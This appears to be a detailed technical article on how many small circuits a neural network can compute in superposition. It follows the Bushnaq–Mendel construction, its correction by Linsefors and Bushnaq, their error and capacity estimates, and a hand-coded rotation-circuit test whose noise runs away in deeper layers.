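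The one-layer result is right because each circuit's subspace catches only about a fiftieth of the stray signal. The stray signal has a length of 4, so each circuit picks up about 0.08, compared with a correct signal of length 2. The problem starts in the next layer, which applies the weights of all 10,000 circuits to the same stream.

The growth factor is the same for a plain MLP without a residual stream, where d and D are again the numbers of neurons per layer. The hand-coded test in *Rotations in superposition* has this form, with D = 1,000, d = 4 and T = 557, the largest number of circuits that its method of assigning neurons could place. For these sizes,

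√(Td/D) = √(557 × 4 / 1,000) = √2.228 ≈ 1.5.

This calculation assumes that the test does not suppress noise, although it does. Under that assumption, an error of 0.1 would pass 1, the size of the signal, after six more layers. With 250 circuits, the number that dedicated neurons allow, the error would stay the same size from layer to layer. With 62,500 circuits, the most that the network's weights could specify, the error would grow by a factor of about 16 per layer, and an error of 0.01 would exceed the signal within two layers. The more of the capacity predicted by the one-layer estimate a network uses, the fewer layers it can have before the circuits stop working.

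Hänni and colleagues place correction layers between layers of logic gates. The general construction has no such layers, and it could not simply use theirs, which rely on every true value being 0 or 1. Shi and colleagues describe another approach, by Adler and Shavit (2024), which makes it possible to chain layers by sorting inputs according to how many outputs each one influences.

### What the correction left standing

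Linsefors also wrote in the comment that Bushnaq had already suggested a different embedding, which seemed to work. The corrected construction appeared in June 2025. In August, a notice at the top of the original post acknowledged that some of the mathematics was wrong but said the broad conclusions were largely unaffected.

The main remaining conclusion is that capacity grows with the number of weights, though the corrected version sets a stricter limit on how many circuits can be active at once. The related claim that a network cannot hold more independent operations than it has parameters also still holds. The notice withdraws the error calculation, and with it the assurance that the 2024 weight matrices would work at any depth.

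Three other conclusions, about the internal structure of a network built this way, don't depend on the faulty step. First, a circuit's layers need not match those of the large network. Bushnaq and Mendel lined them up for convenience, but the copies of one circuit neuron could be spread over several layers, and someone who examined the activations of a single layer would then see many half-finished results. Second, a circuit need not represent its variables as single directions. It occupies a subspace of several dimensions and can use that subspace in any way, so a method that looks for one direction per feature might divide the subspace up wrongly. Third, the large network's parameters are a sum of T parts, one for each circuit. If trained networks have this property too, it may be possible to recover the parts from the weights, which is the aim of parameter decomposition.

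Bushnaq and Mendel designed the construction to make proofs easy, and from the start they thought that real networks probably work differently. The construction ignores the tendency of some circuits to be active together, which might change the best layout. They also did not know whether real data are sparse in a way that would lead training to produce circuits like those in the construction.

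## The corrected construction of 2025

The corrected construction, by Linsefors and Bushnaq, packs plain MLPs without a residual stream, so d and D again stand for the numbers of neurons per layer in a circuit and in the large network. In layer l, circuit t turns its previous activations aₜˡ⁻¹ into

aₜˡ = ReLU(wₜˡ aₜˡ⁻¹),

where wₜˡ is a given d × d matrix of weights. The large network computes Aˡ = ReLU(Wˡ Aˡ⁻¹), and the task is to find suitable D × D matrices Wˡ. The new error estimate follows the noise through all the layers. According to Linsefors and Bushnaq, the result carries over to networks with a residual stream, though not with the embedding of 2024.

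### Conditions on the circuits

The construction rests on four assumptions.

1. Few circuits are active at once: z is much smaller than D/d, the number of circuits that dedicated neurons allow.
2. An inactive circuit is robust to noise: a small error in its activations in one layer does not change its activations in the next.
3. All neurons of an inactive circuit have the value zero.
4. The weights of different circuits are uncorrelated.

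Noise robustness is the most important of these for the error calculation, and many circuits lack it. A neuron that computes ReLU(x) passes on a stray input of 0.1 unchanged, whereas one that computes ReLU(x − 0.25) outputs zero. An inactive circuit therefore needs negative biases to be both silent and robust, but the equations above contain no biases. The usual substitute for a bias, a weight on an extra neuron that always outputs 1, doesn't work here because that neuron would never be at zero. Linsefors and Bushnaq left this problem for later work, but they write that adding two neurons to a circuit can make it robust without changing what it does. For small circuits, this greatly reduces the number that fit. That number is proportional to 1/d², so going from four neurons to six more than halves it.

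Uncorrelated weights make the errors from different circuits point in unrelated directions, so the errors partly cancel. Circuits that do similar jobs could share some components, but their errors might then add up systematically.

*Rotations in superposition* adds a fifth assumption, that an active circuit does not enlarge errors relative to its signal from one layer to the next. The construction had needed this all along. If every layer enlarged errors by half, an error of 0.14 would exceed a signal of 1 after five more layers. An exchange with a reader of the same report brought out another assumption, that the input determines from the start which circuits will be active for the whole run. In a real network, which circuits become active later would probably depend on what earlier layers had computed.

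### How the circuits share neurons

The 2024 layout placed the copies of each circuit neuron at random, so two circuits could share several of them by chance. The new layout prevents this. It divides each layer of the large network into d blocks of D/d neurons. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first block, the second into the second block, and so on. This keeps the neurons of a single circuit apart, which is useful because they often fire together. Within its block, each circuit neuron is copied onto S neurons of the large network, where S is called the redundancy. Two circuits can share at most one of these neurons in each block.

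For example, suppose S = 3 and a block has nine neurons in a 3 × 3 grid. The three rows, three columns and six diagonals (which wrap around the edges) make 12 sets of three neurons. Any two sets share at most one neuron, so 12 circuits can use the nine neurons. Suppose the circuit on the top row has the value 1 and all the others are inactive. The average over the top row is 1, as it should be. The average over any column or diagonal is 1/3, because one of its three neurons is in the top row, and the average over either of the other rows is 0.

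Twelve is the most that nine neurons can hold at this redundancy. A block of N neurons contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Each circuit uses up S(S − 1)/2 of them, and no pair can serve two circuits, so

T ≤ N(N − 1) / (S(S − 1)), with N = D/d.

Linsefors first got this bound and its proof from ChatGPT. Layouts that reach the bound exactly are called Steiner systems, and they exist only for certain sizes. The bound also limits S for a given network, so packing in more circuits means each circuit neuron can have fewer large neurons.

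Linsefors and Bushnaq use a simpler method, which works for any size but finds fewer sets. Each set consists of S neurons at equal distances from one another. Sets with the same spacing never overlap. Two sets with different spacings s and s′ can share two neurons only if i · s = j · s′ for some whole numbers i and j between 1 and S − 1, so the method uses only spacings for which this cannot happen. Spacings of 2 and 4 would conflict, since 2 × 2 = 1 × 4. With S = 6, spacings of 7 and 11 do not conflict, because i would have to be a multiple of 11 but is at most 5. A spacing is safe if all its prime factors are larger than S, and so is the product of such a spacing and a power of S.

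In the hand-coded test, with blocks of 250 neurons and S = 6, this rule leaves 17 spacings between 1 and 49. They provide 557 sets, which is why the test uses 557 circuits. The bound for these sizes is 2,075, so a better method might fit more circuits at the same redundancy.

### The packed weights

Two matrices connect each circuit to the large network. The embedding matrix Eₜ has D rows and d columns, with a 1 wherever a large neuron stands for a circuit neuron and a 0 elsewhere. The read-out matrix is

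Uₜ = Eₜᵀ / S,

which takes the average of the S large neurons that stand for each circuit neuron. If circuit t were alone in the network, all S of these neurons would receive the same number, and the average would be exactly right:

Uₜ · ReLU(Eₜ wₜ aₜ) = ReLU(wₜ aₜ).

No entry of Eₜ is negative. A negative entry would reverse the sign of a neuron's input, so the ReLU would block values it should pass, and vice versa.

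From the second layer on, the weights of the large network are

Wˡ = Σₜ Eₜˡ wₜˡ Uₜˡ⁻¹.

For each circuit, Uₜˡ⁻¹ reads the d activations from the previous layer, wₜˡ applies the circuit's own weights, and Eₜˡ spreads the results over the large neurons of the next layer. The matrix Wˡ combines all three steps, and its output goes directly into the ReLU. E and U have superscripts because every layer has its own layout. All layers use the same collection of sets, but a random shuffle in each layer determines which circuit gets which set.

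The first layer is an exception. Linsefors and Bushnaq are free to choose how the inputs enter the large network, so they apply each circuit's first weights before embedding:

A⁰ = Σₜ Eₜ¹ wₜ¹ aₜ⁰, with W¹ equal to the identity matrix.

The first layer therefore never has to read a circuit's values out of shared neurons. The paper concedes that this may look like cheating, but a trained network could learn to do the same. Because the first layer skips this step, a network with only one layer of computation does not have the construction's largest error. A small trained model of that kind does not need to learn to suppress the error, so it cannot show how a deeper network would.

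### Interference in the first layer

A circuit's error is the difference between the large network's readout for it and what the circuit would have computed alone. The following estimates assume that an active circuit's activations have length 1 and that its weights preserve length. The running example is a network with D = 10,000 and T = 10,000 circuits of width d = 10, of which z = 2 are active. Giving each circuit its own neurons would allow only 1,000 circuits. The bound above limits S to at most 10. The prime-spacing method reaches only S = 5, because at S = 6 it produces only about 8,200 sets.

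There is no error at layer 0. At layer 1, the only error is overlap error, the direct effect of active circuits on the circuits that share neurons with them. Two circuits share neurons with probability S²d/D, which is 2.5 per cent in the example with S = 5. If they do, the average for one picks up 1/S of the other's activations. The mean square of this error is

(S²d/D) · (1/S²) = d/D,

and S cancels out. With z active circuits, the typical overlap error is √(zd/D) on an inactive circuit and √((z − 1)d/D) on an active one, which does not interfere with itself. In the example these are 0.045 and 0.032.

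Most inactive circuits have no error. With S = 5, about 500 of the 10,000 circuits share neurons with an active one, and each picks up an error of 0.2. With S = 10, about 2,000 pick up an error of 0.1. The root mean square error is 0.045 in both cases. The formula slightly overestimates the error because it treats the layouts as random. *Rotations in superposition* replaces d/D with d/D − 1/(ST), which lowers the mean square by 2 per cent in this example and by about 7 per cent in the smaller network of the hand-coded test.

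### How the ReLU stops the noise

In the second layer, the weights of all 10,000 circuits, active or not, act on these stray values, which produces propagation error. Without suppression, this error would grow by a factor of √(Td/D) per layer, as in the 2024 version. In the example, that factor is 3.2.

A large neuron lets noise through only if an active circuit is using it. If none is, the neuron should output zero, and noise robustness means that a small disturbance leaves its input at or below zero. The ReLU outputs exactly zero for such inputs, which removes the noise. If an active circuit is using the neuron, it has to pass the signal on, and the noise passes with it. In the example, the two active circuits use 100 of the 10,000 neurons in a layer, so at least 99 per cent of the neurons block noise.

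An active circuit reads only its own neurons, all of which may be open. With S = 5 it shares neurons with about 250 inactive circuits. Around 5 per cent of those, or 12 to 13, picked up a stray value of 0.2 in the layer before. Their weights turn these values in unrelated directions, and the active circuit receives a fifth of each, or 0.04. Together they typically come to √12.5 × 0.04, or 0.14. The general formula is

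√(Td/D) · √(zd/D) = √(zTd²/D²).

This result depends on using a new layout in each layer. If circuits kept the same neighbours throughout, all 250 neighbours of an active circuit would pick up a stray value from it in one layer and pass that noise back to it in the next. The error at layer 2 would then be about 0.65. Linsefors and Bushnaq noticed the need to reshuffle only when they implemented the construction in code.

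Noise does not build up in inactive circuits. Propagation error can reach them only through the few neurons they share with active circuits, and it adds less than 0.01 at layer 2. Their main error is fresh overlap error, which stays at √(zd/D) in every layer because error from earlier layers does not carry over.

Active circuits cannot get rid of their errors in this way, because they have to respond to their inputs. An active circuit carries its old error forward at about the same size and receives a new contribution in every layer from the second on. These contributions are independent, so their squares add up, and the typical error at layer l is

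√((l − 1) · zTd²/D²).

| Layer | Inactive circuits | Active circuits | Without noise suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.03 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.24 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.42 | over 1,000 |

Suppression does not reduce the error on active circuits at layer 2. It does from layer 3 on, because the inactive circuits that feed noise to the active ones still have an error of 0.045 instead of 0.14 or more. At this rate, the typical error on an active circuit would not reach the size of the signal until layer 51.

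A third possible source of error is interference that pushes a neuron across the threshold of its ReLU, turning it on when it should be off, or the reverse. If an active circuit's neuron should have an input of −0.1 and interference adds 0.3, the neuron outputs 0.2 instead of 0, an error of 0.2. If it should have an input of 0.1 and interference subtracts 0.3, it outputs 0 instead of 0.1, an error of 0.1. The estimates for overlap and propagation error treat every neuron of an active circuit as on, so they already include the full 0.3 in both cases. Linsefors and Bushnaq therefore add nothing for the third error.

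The calculation assumes that noise never switches on a neuron that only inactive circuits use. If it does, that neuron also passes on noise, and errors grow faster than the formulas allow. This happened in the hand-coded test.

### The worst case

A typical error of 0.14 may be acceptable, but some circuits will have much larger errors on some inputs. The worst overlap error occurs on an inactive circuit that shares neurons with all z active ones. It can be as large as z/S, so greater redundancy lowers the limit. In the example, the limit is 0.2 with S = 10 and 0.4 with S = 5. With S = 5, about six of the 10,000 circuits share neurons with both active ones on an average input. If S were 1, an inactive circuit that shared neurons with a single active one would pick up the entire signal.

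Propagation error has no such simple limit. Linsefors and Bushnaq treat it as normally distributed because it is the sum of many small contributions. The largest of n independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is typically about σ√(2 ln n). Each choice of z active circuits out of T gives a different input with z errors to check, so n is z times the number of choices. In the example, n is about 100 million, and the largest error is about six times the typical one. The largest error is therefore 0.86 at layer 2, just below the signal, and 1.2 at layer 3. By layer 3, at least one circuit would probably fail on at least one pair of active circuits, although the typical error is only 0.20.

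This estimate is rough for two reasons. First, the draws are not fully independent, because the layout is the same for every input, though Linsefors and Bushnaq argue that this matters little when z is much smaller than T. Second, an active circuit receives only about a dozen contributions when S = 5, which is few for a normal approximation this far from the centre. It would receive about 200 when S = 10.

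### How many circuits fit

The two kinds of error depend differently on the number of active circuits. The square of the typical error is proportional to zTd²/D², so keeping it small requires T to be well below D²/(zd²). For the worst case, one multiplies the square by 2 ln n. The number of ways to choose z circuits out of T grows roughly as Tᶻ, so its logarithm grows as z · ln T, and this contributes a second factor of z. All errors stay small only if z²Td² · ln T is small compared with D². Leaving out the logarithm, the largest number of circuits is about

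T ≈ D² / (z²d²).

Doubling the number of active circuits thus halves the capacity if only typical errors matter, and cuts it to about a quarter if every circuit must work on every input. The 2024 formula had a single factor of z.

The layer 2 errors below are for D = 10,000 and d = 10, with all unspecified constants set to 1. The calculation no longer holds once an error exceeds 1, so a larger value means only that some circuit fails.

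| Circuits T | Active circuits z | Typical error | Largest error over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.22 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.32 | 4.0 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 0.45 | 3.0 |

With 100,000 circuits, the typical error for z = 2 passes 1 soon after layer 6. The bound also limits redundancy to S = 3, and the prime-spacing method achieves only S = 2. An inactive circuit that shares neurons with both active ones can then pick up a stray value as large as the real signal. On an average input this happens to one or two circuits. Noise robustness cannot protect them, because a circuit that filtered out an error that large would also filter out its proper input.

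With ten circuits active, the gain over dedicated neurons disappears if the network has to work on every input. Keeping the largest error at layer 2 below 1 limits it to about 900 circuits, fewer than the 1,000 that dedicated neurons hold with no error. An error of 1 is a very generous limit. With two circuits active and the largest error held to a quarter of the signal, the network fits about 1,100 circuits, hardly more than 1,000. A wider network, with D = 100,000, fits about 70,000 by the same standard, seven times as many as dedicated neurons hold. In the formula, capacity rises with the square of the width, but the advantage over dedicated neurons may be small or absent at moderate sizes.

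*Ping pong computation in superposition*, a later post about circuits that run one at a time, takes this doubt further. Neural networks can greatly magnify small changes in their inputs, so the constants that the formulas omit may be very large for any construction that lets noise into its intermediate layers. The post therefore favours constructions with no error, for which one can give exact sizes. The fifth assumption excludes circuits that magnify errors, but it also narrows the range of circuits the capacity formula covers.

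Quadratic growth has independent support. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, for a broad class of tasks that includes logical operations on pairs of inputs. The bound applies to a design that can perform any task in a large family when given the right weights. Shi and colleagues point out that it assumes a fixed depth and a fixed number of bits per weight, and that it doesn't limit a network built for one particular task. In both the bound and the corrected construction, capacity grows with the number of weights. By contrast, Linsefors's formula for storage allows about 10²⁶ sets of ten features in the example network when two sets are active.

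The network size that Adler and Shavit's construction needs grows even faster with the number of active inputs. It computes exact logical operations when at most two inputs are on, and according to Shi and colleagues, allowing k inputs to be on increases the required size by a factor that includes k · 2ᵏ. In the corrected construction, the width needed for a given set of circuits grows roughly in proportion to z, but the outputs have small errors.

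### Few neurons per circuit

With S = 5, each circuit in the example uses Sd = 50 neurons per layer, or 0.5% of the total. Linsefors and Bushnaq tentatively predict that networks that compute in superposition over several layers generally have sparse connections of this kind.

Linsefors and Bushnaq argue that a neuron cannot separate signal from noise, so any connection that passes one also passes the other. The neurons of an active circuit must be open. If every circuit used most of the neurons, a single active circuit would open most of the layer, noise could pass between inactive circuits, and errors would again grow by √(Td/D) per layer. Avoiding this without sparse connections would require some other way of removing noise, which they think would be difficult with MLP layers alone. Transformers also contain operations that MLPs lack, such as layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's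 activations, and the softmax in attention, but they had not investigated whether these could help. Linsefors expects some sparse connections anyway because they are such an easy way to reduce noise, and early training runs with noisy inputs gave her weak evidence for this expectation.

Sparse connections in a trained network are not enough to confirm this explanation. Shi and colleagues describe a trained network with 50 neurons in which each feature uses only five to seven. That network has a single layer and therefore no propagation error to suppress, so its connections must be sparse for another reason.

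The prediction might also seem to conflict with how often neurons fire in real models. Only about 1 per cent of the large network's neurons are active in the example, compared with about 20 per cent of MLP neurons in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports about 18 per cent for a small 162-million-parameter transformer and about 7 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H. More active circuits would not explain rates of around 20 per cent, because about 40 circuits would have to be on at once in the example, and the typical error at layer 2 would then be 0.63.

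But sparse connections do not require neurons to fire rarely. The construction removes noise where the activation function is flat, and a single ReLU is flat only when it is off. A pair of ReLUs can produce a second flat region, as in

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

When x is below 0, both neurons are off and f is 0. When x is above 1, both are on and f is 1. At x = 1.4 the outputs are 1.4 and 0.4, and if noise raises x to 1.6 they become 1.6 and 0.6. The difference is still 1, so the pair blocks noise while both neurons are firing. A network could embed its circuits in such pairs, and different circuits in the same layer could use different combinations. Linsefors and Bushnaq don't think using two neurons per pair has to be wasteful, since a circuit that can use f directly may need a smaller width d.

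The low firing rate is thus specific to this version of the construction, and firing rates alone cannot confirm or refute the prediction. Testing it would require identifying the circuits in a trained network and counting the neurons each one uses.

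## A hand-coded test with rotation circuits

Linsefors built a small network by hand to check the mathematics of the corrected construction. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, the June 2025 report on that construction, already mentioned that she had run into "fiddly details" the theory did not cover. She and Bushnaq published the finished test in December 2025 as *Rotations in superposition*. They calculated every weight from the formulas instead of training the network, then ran it and compared its readouts with what each circuit would have computed alone.

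Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle in every layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq chose the angles at random. They used rotations only for their simplicity. They say that better methods exist for packing rotations alone, but they wanted to test a method meant for many kinds of circuit.

### The circuit and its on-indicator

The first attempt used plain rotations, which were unsuitable because the circuit was not robust to noise. A rotation preserves length, so a stray input of length 0.1 comes out with length 0.1.

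They therefore gave each circuit an on-indicator α, a value that is 1 when the circuit should run and 0 when it should stay silent. For an arrow x = (x₀, x₁) and an angle θ, each layer computes

new x₀ = ReLU(x₀ cos θ − x₁ sin θ + 2α − 1) − new α

new x₁ = ReLU(x₀ sin θ + x₁ cos θ + 2α − 1) − new α.

When α is 1, each ReLU receives a rotated coordinate plus 1. The arrow's length is at most 1, so this sum is never negative and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. Subtracting α then gives the rotated coordinate. When α is 0, each ReLU receives the rotated coordinate minus 1 and outputs zero. With θ = 90°, an active circuit turns (1, 0) into (0, 1). If an inactive circuit with the same θ picks up the stray values x = (0.1, 0) and α = 0.1, its ReLUs receive −0.8 and −0.7 and output zero, which removes the noise.

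The indicator has to survive noise as well. Its rule is

new α = ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5),

which gives 0 for any α up to 0.25, 1 for any α from 0.75 upwards, and a straight line in between.

A single ReLU can't remove small errors near both 0 and 1. ReLU(2α − 1) maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, and it blocks small errors near 0, but it doubles errors near 1. An active circuit whose indicator starts at 0.9 switches off after four layers, as the indicator falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and then 0. Changing the slope or threshold doesn't help, because any ReLU that is zero for small positive α and reaches 1 at α = 1 must have a slope greater than 1, which amplifies errors near 1. The second ReLU cancels that slope near α = 1, so the pair maps 0.9 to 1.3 − 0.3 = 1.

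Each circuit has four neurons, two for the indicator and two for the arrow. In an active circuit they hold 1.5, 0.5, x₀ + 1 and x₁ + 1, and in an inactive circuit they all hold 0. Later neurons compute α as the difference between the first two values. The equations of the corrected construction left out the negative biases, which here are −0.5, −1.5, −1 and −1 for the four neurons.

Half of every circuit therefore only carries a yes-or-no value from one layer to the next. Linsefors and Bushnaq admit that this may look silly, but suggest thinking of it as a stand-in for more complicated logic that decides, layer by layer, which circuits should run.

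### What had to change in the construction

Rotation circuits violate the corrected construction's assumption that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated. Every circuit adds twice its indicator to the input of all four neurons, and only the sines and cosines differ between circuits.

With the sizes used in the test, the old weights would have failed almost at once. An active circuit shares neurons with about 74 others. Each of these gets a stray indicator value of 1/6, because one of the six large neurons that represent each of its own neurons is on. The old weights would double these values and pass them on, always with a positive sign. Across a block of 250 large neurons, this would add an average of 0.59 to each neuron's input, and a neuron in the first block needs only 0.5 to switch on.

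Linsefors and Bushnaq therefore split each circuit's weights wₜ into the average over all circuits, w̄, and the remainder, Δwₜ. The remainders go into the large network as before, and the average gets a matrix of its own:

Wˡ = w̄ ⊗ Mˡ + Σₜ Eₜˡ Δwₜˡ Uₜˡ⁻¹.

The symbol ⊗ means that each of the 16 entries of w̄ multiplies a whole copy of the 250 × 250 matrix Mˡ. An entry of Mˡ is 1/S if a circuit connects the two large neurons, and a small negative number −χ otherwise. The value of χ is chosen so that the shared signal one circuit receives from another averages out to zero, while each circuit still receives its own shared signal at full strength. The signal from other circuits still varies considerably around that average, because the shared signal is stronger than the arrow. At the two arrow neurons, the shared signal has a squared length of 8, compared with 1 for the arrow.

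The roughly 13 circuits that share a large neuron must also have the same bias at the corresponding neuron, because the large neuron has only one bias. The rotation circuits meet this requirement. If the biases of other circuits differ only in size, rescaling the weights can make the biases match. If the signs differ too, positive and negative biases need separate neurons, which can make d up to twice as large and cut the capacity to as little as a quarter.

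Rotations exactly satisfy the added condition that active circuits must not enlarge errors, because rotating an arrow also rotates its error and changes neither length. The condition doesn't have to hold strictly in every layer, since a circuit with few layers can tolerate some growth in its errors and a deeper one could clean up its values every few layers.

### Five rotations in a network of 1,000 neurons

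The main test packed 557 four-neuron circuits into layers of 1,000 neurons, with a redundancy of six. Five layers followed the input layer, each performing one rotation. Active circuits started with α = 1 and a random arrow of length 1, and all others started at zero.

With one active circuit, Linsefors and Bushnaq ran the network 557 times, once for each circuit. With two or three, they ran it 55,700 times on random pairs or triples. They measured the error as the distance between the arrow read from the large network and the correct one. They treated an error of 1 as the level of guessing, because that is the error from always answering with the zero vector, the average of all directions. This level is easy to beat, since an arrow of the right length that points 60 degrees away from the correct one also has an error of 1.

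| Active circuits | Rotations for which the average circuit beats guessing | Rotations for which every circuit does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

The last column may be slightly optimistic. The random runs covered at most 36 per cent of the possible pairs and 0.2 per cent of the triples. Linsefors and Bushnaq increased the sample until the largest error fluctuated only a little.

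The failure at three active circuits does not require an unlucky layout. In the first layer, an active circuit that shares neurons with another active circuit receives a sixth of that circuit's input, most of which is the shared indicator signal. This moves its arrow by 0.30 to 0.64. One overlapping circuit therefore never raises the error to the level of guessing, but two can move the arrow by up to 1.28. In about one triple in twenty, some circuit shares neurons with both of the others, and its typical error is 0.97 after a single rotation.

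### Measured and predicted errors

Linsefors and Bushnaq adapted the earlier error formulas to the new weights. Let q = d/D − 1/(ST), which is 0.0037 here. For active circuits, the predicted mean square error after l rotations is

(l − 1) · Tq² · (z + 8(z − 1)) + 9l · q(z − 1).

The first term is mainly propagation error and the second is overlap error. The 8 comes from the shared signal, and the 9 from the shared signal and the arrow together. With one active circuit the shared signal causes no error, because each circuit receives its own exactly. A second active circuit multiplies the first term by ten, whereas the general formula for uncorrelated circuits would only double it. For the sizes in the test, the square root of the formula gives these typical errors:

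| Rotation | z = 1 | z = 2 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

According to the formula, the average circuit should have beaten guessing in all five rotations, even with three circuits active. The measured errors matched the predictions well in the first layer with one active circuit. With more circuits active, the errors were often larger than predicted, and the gap widened with depth. With one active circuit, the average circuit no longer beat guessing after the fifth rotation, so its mean square error was more than 30 times the predicted value.

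Linsefors and Bushnaq saw no easy way to derive the part of the formula that covers the scatter caused by shared weights, so they assumed that it follows the same expression as the rest and tested this on made-up circuits. The fit was good for small errors and low redundancy, and off by up to 50 per cent elsewhere, which is far too little to account for a factor of 30. The formula also predicts that the mean square error grows by the same amount in each layer, but the measured error grew by more with each layer.

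The predictions for the indicators also held in the early layers and failed in the later ones. On active circuits, the indicator should have no error, because its two neurons have identical incoming weights in every circuit. They therefore receive identical interference, and the subtraction removes it. On inactive circuits, the predictions failed at an earlier layer.

### Runaway activation

The formula no longer holds once noise switches on neurons that only inactive circuits use. One active circuit should switch on 24 of the 1,000 neurons in a layer, and three should switch on at most 72. Linsefors and Bushnaq found more neurons on than this once errors had grown. Each extra neuron lets through noise, which switches on more neurons in the next layer. They call this a "seizure", a name a reader suggested.

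They trace the start of it to the indicators of inactive circuits. The step function blocks errors up to 0.25. With one active circuit, an inactive indicator starts with an error of at most 1/6, so the step function blocks it. With two active circuits, the indicator of an inactive circuit that shares neurons with both starts with an error of 1/3, and the step function lets part of it through. This affects about ten of the 557 circuits on an average input with two active circuits, and about 27 with three.

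If a circuit ran alone, an indicator error above 0.25 would not always make it fail. An error of 0.4 would shrink to 0.3, then 0.1, then 0. Only errors above 0.5 would grow, from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1. But in the packed network, other circuits use the same neurons, and while those neurons are on, they also pass on noise from the other circuits.

This does not yet explain why the network also failed with a single active circuit, where no indicator starts out above the limit. The shared biases are a likely reason. In the theory, the noise from each inactive circuit alone leaves the neuron's input at or below zero, so the sum over all inactive circuits is at or below zero too. That argument works if each circuit adds its own negative bias. In the test, a large neuron adds up the noise from about 13 circuits but has only one bias to offset it. A stray indicator value of 1/6 raises the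 neuron's input by 1/3, less than the 0.5 it needs to switch on, but several such circuits together can exceed 0.5, even after the negative entries of Mˡ have subtracted the average. The first of the four blocks has the weakest bias and holds indicator neurons, which fits the observation that seizures start there.

### How wide a network would have to be

In a reply to a comment, Linsefors wrote that the construction works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. She based this on plots of the errors at different sizes, and added that the networks she could run on her laptop left little room for superposition under that condition.

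The quantity T(d/D)² is the number of weights in all the circuits divided by the number in the large network, since each circuit has d² weights between two layers and the large network has D². In the main test it was 0.0089. Keeping it below 0.004 with D = 1,000 and d = 4 limits T to 250. The large network could hold that many circuits with no error by giving each one its own neurons, so the construction gains nothing at this size.

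The balance improves with width. The condition gives T < 0.004 · (D/d)², and the dedicated layout holds D/d circuits, so the ratio between the two is 0.004 · D/d. Superposition breaks even at D = 250d and holds ten times as many circuits at D = 2,500d. For circuits with four neurons:

| Neurons per layer | Circuits with dedicated neurons | Circuits with T(d/D)² = 0.004 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
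| 1,000 | 250 | 250 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 25,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 2,500,000 | 100 |

A tenfold gain therefore takes 10,000 neurons per layer and 100 million weights between layers, a hundred times as many as in the test. For circuits of ten neurons, the same gain takes 25,000 neurons per layer.

These figures are rough, and probably too favourable when several circuits are active, because the condition does not include z. For 25,000 circuits in a network with 10,000 neurons per layer, the formula predicts a typical error after five rotations of about 0.13 with one active circuit, 0.42 with two and 0.58 with three, even if no runaway occurs. The condition also omits the logarithm in the worst-case formula. If T · log T · (d/D)² must not exceed its value for 250 circuits in 1,000 neurons, a tenfold gain needs a width of about 4,900d, almost twice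 the width needed without the logarithm.

The test therefore casts doubt on the predicted growth with the square of the width only for narrow networks. One reader concluded that the assumption behind the capacity formula fails in practice, since inactive circuits do switch on. Linsefors replied that they switch on only when the errors become large enough, and that sufficiently large T, D and S should prevent this. Nobody has yet run the construction at a width where it should clearly beat dedicated neurons.

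### Proposed remedies

The same reader suggested protecting the indicators with extra copies, since the network fails when it loses track of which circuits are on. Linsefors answered that the construction already does something similar, because each indicator occupies six pairs of large neurons. She could not raise that number without letting two circuits share more than one neuron in a block. She also did not think that copies within the small circuit would make the noise contributions more independent. She agreed that giving the indicators a larger share of the neurons might be better, but this would make the circuits larger, so fewer would fit.

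A better layout might allow more redundancy without adding neurons. The upper bound for 557 circuits in blocks of 250 is S = 11, although no one has shown that a layout can reach it. At S = 11, an inactive indicator would need three active neighbours instead of two to exceed 0.25. But each large neuron would be shared by about 25 circuits instead of 13, and its single bias would have to suppress the noise from all of them.

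Another proposal was to decide early which circuits are active, before noise builds up, and to store these indicators in T additional neurons. Linsefors pointed out that the network has no T neurons to spare. But it could store the indicators in superposition at the start and copy them from layer to layer without recalculating them. This would keep the noise in that part of the network from growing out of control. It works only if the set of active circuits stays the same throughout, as it does in the test, and she and Bushnaq wanted a method that didn't depend on this.

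The reader thought that an early decision would help even if circuits could switch off later. At most z circuits are active in the first layer, and the network could keep all the others inactive from then on. Linsefors doubted that a real network usually has enough information at that point. The reader replied that after its first attention layer, GPT-2 Small already has a summary of the previous 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) that reflects the topic and whether the text is formal. This might be enough to rule out many circuits. The rotation test cannot settle the disagreement, because it is about how real language models work.

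Linsefors and Bushnaq had also tried an implementation suited to these circuits. They did not publish detailed results, but report that the results looked much the same overall, with average errors smaller by a constant factor.

Linsefors and Bushnaq think that correction layers, like those of Hänni and colleagues, could keep the circuits working for many more layers. But the extra layers use a lot of resources. They could correct the indicator in its current form, but could correct the arrow only if its angles came from a discrete set. Even with such corrections, Linsefors and Bushnaq think it would be very difficult to fit in many more independent circuits.

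Hand-coded weights may also be much worse than those training can find. *Challenge*, a July 2026 follow-up that Bushnaq co-wrote, compared hand-coded and trained networks with one hidden layer on memorising random pairs of tokens. At 90 per cent accuracy, the trained networks stored about 9.7 times as many facts as hand-coded ones of the same size. The task is different and has no propagation error, but the gap is a reason not to treat 557 circuits, or the threshold of 0.004, as a limit on networks in general.

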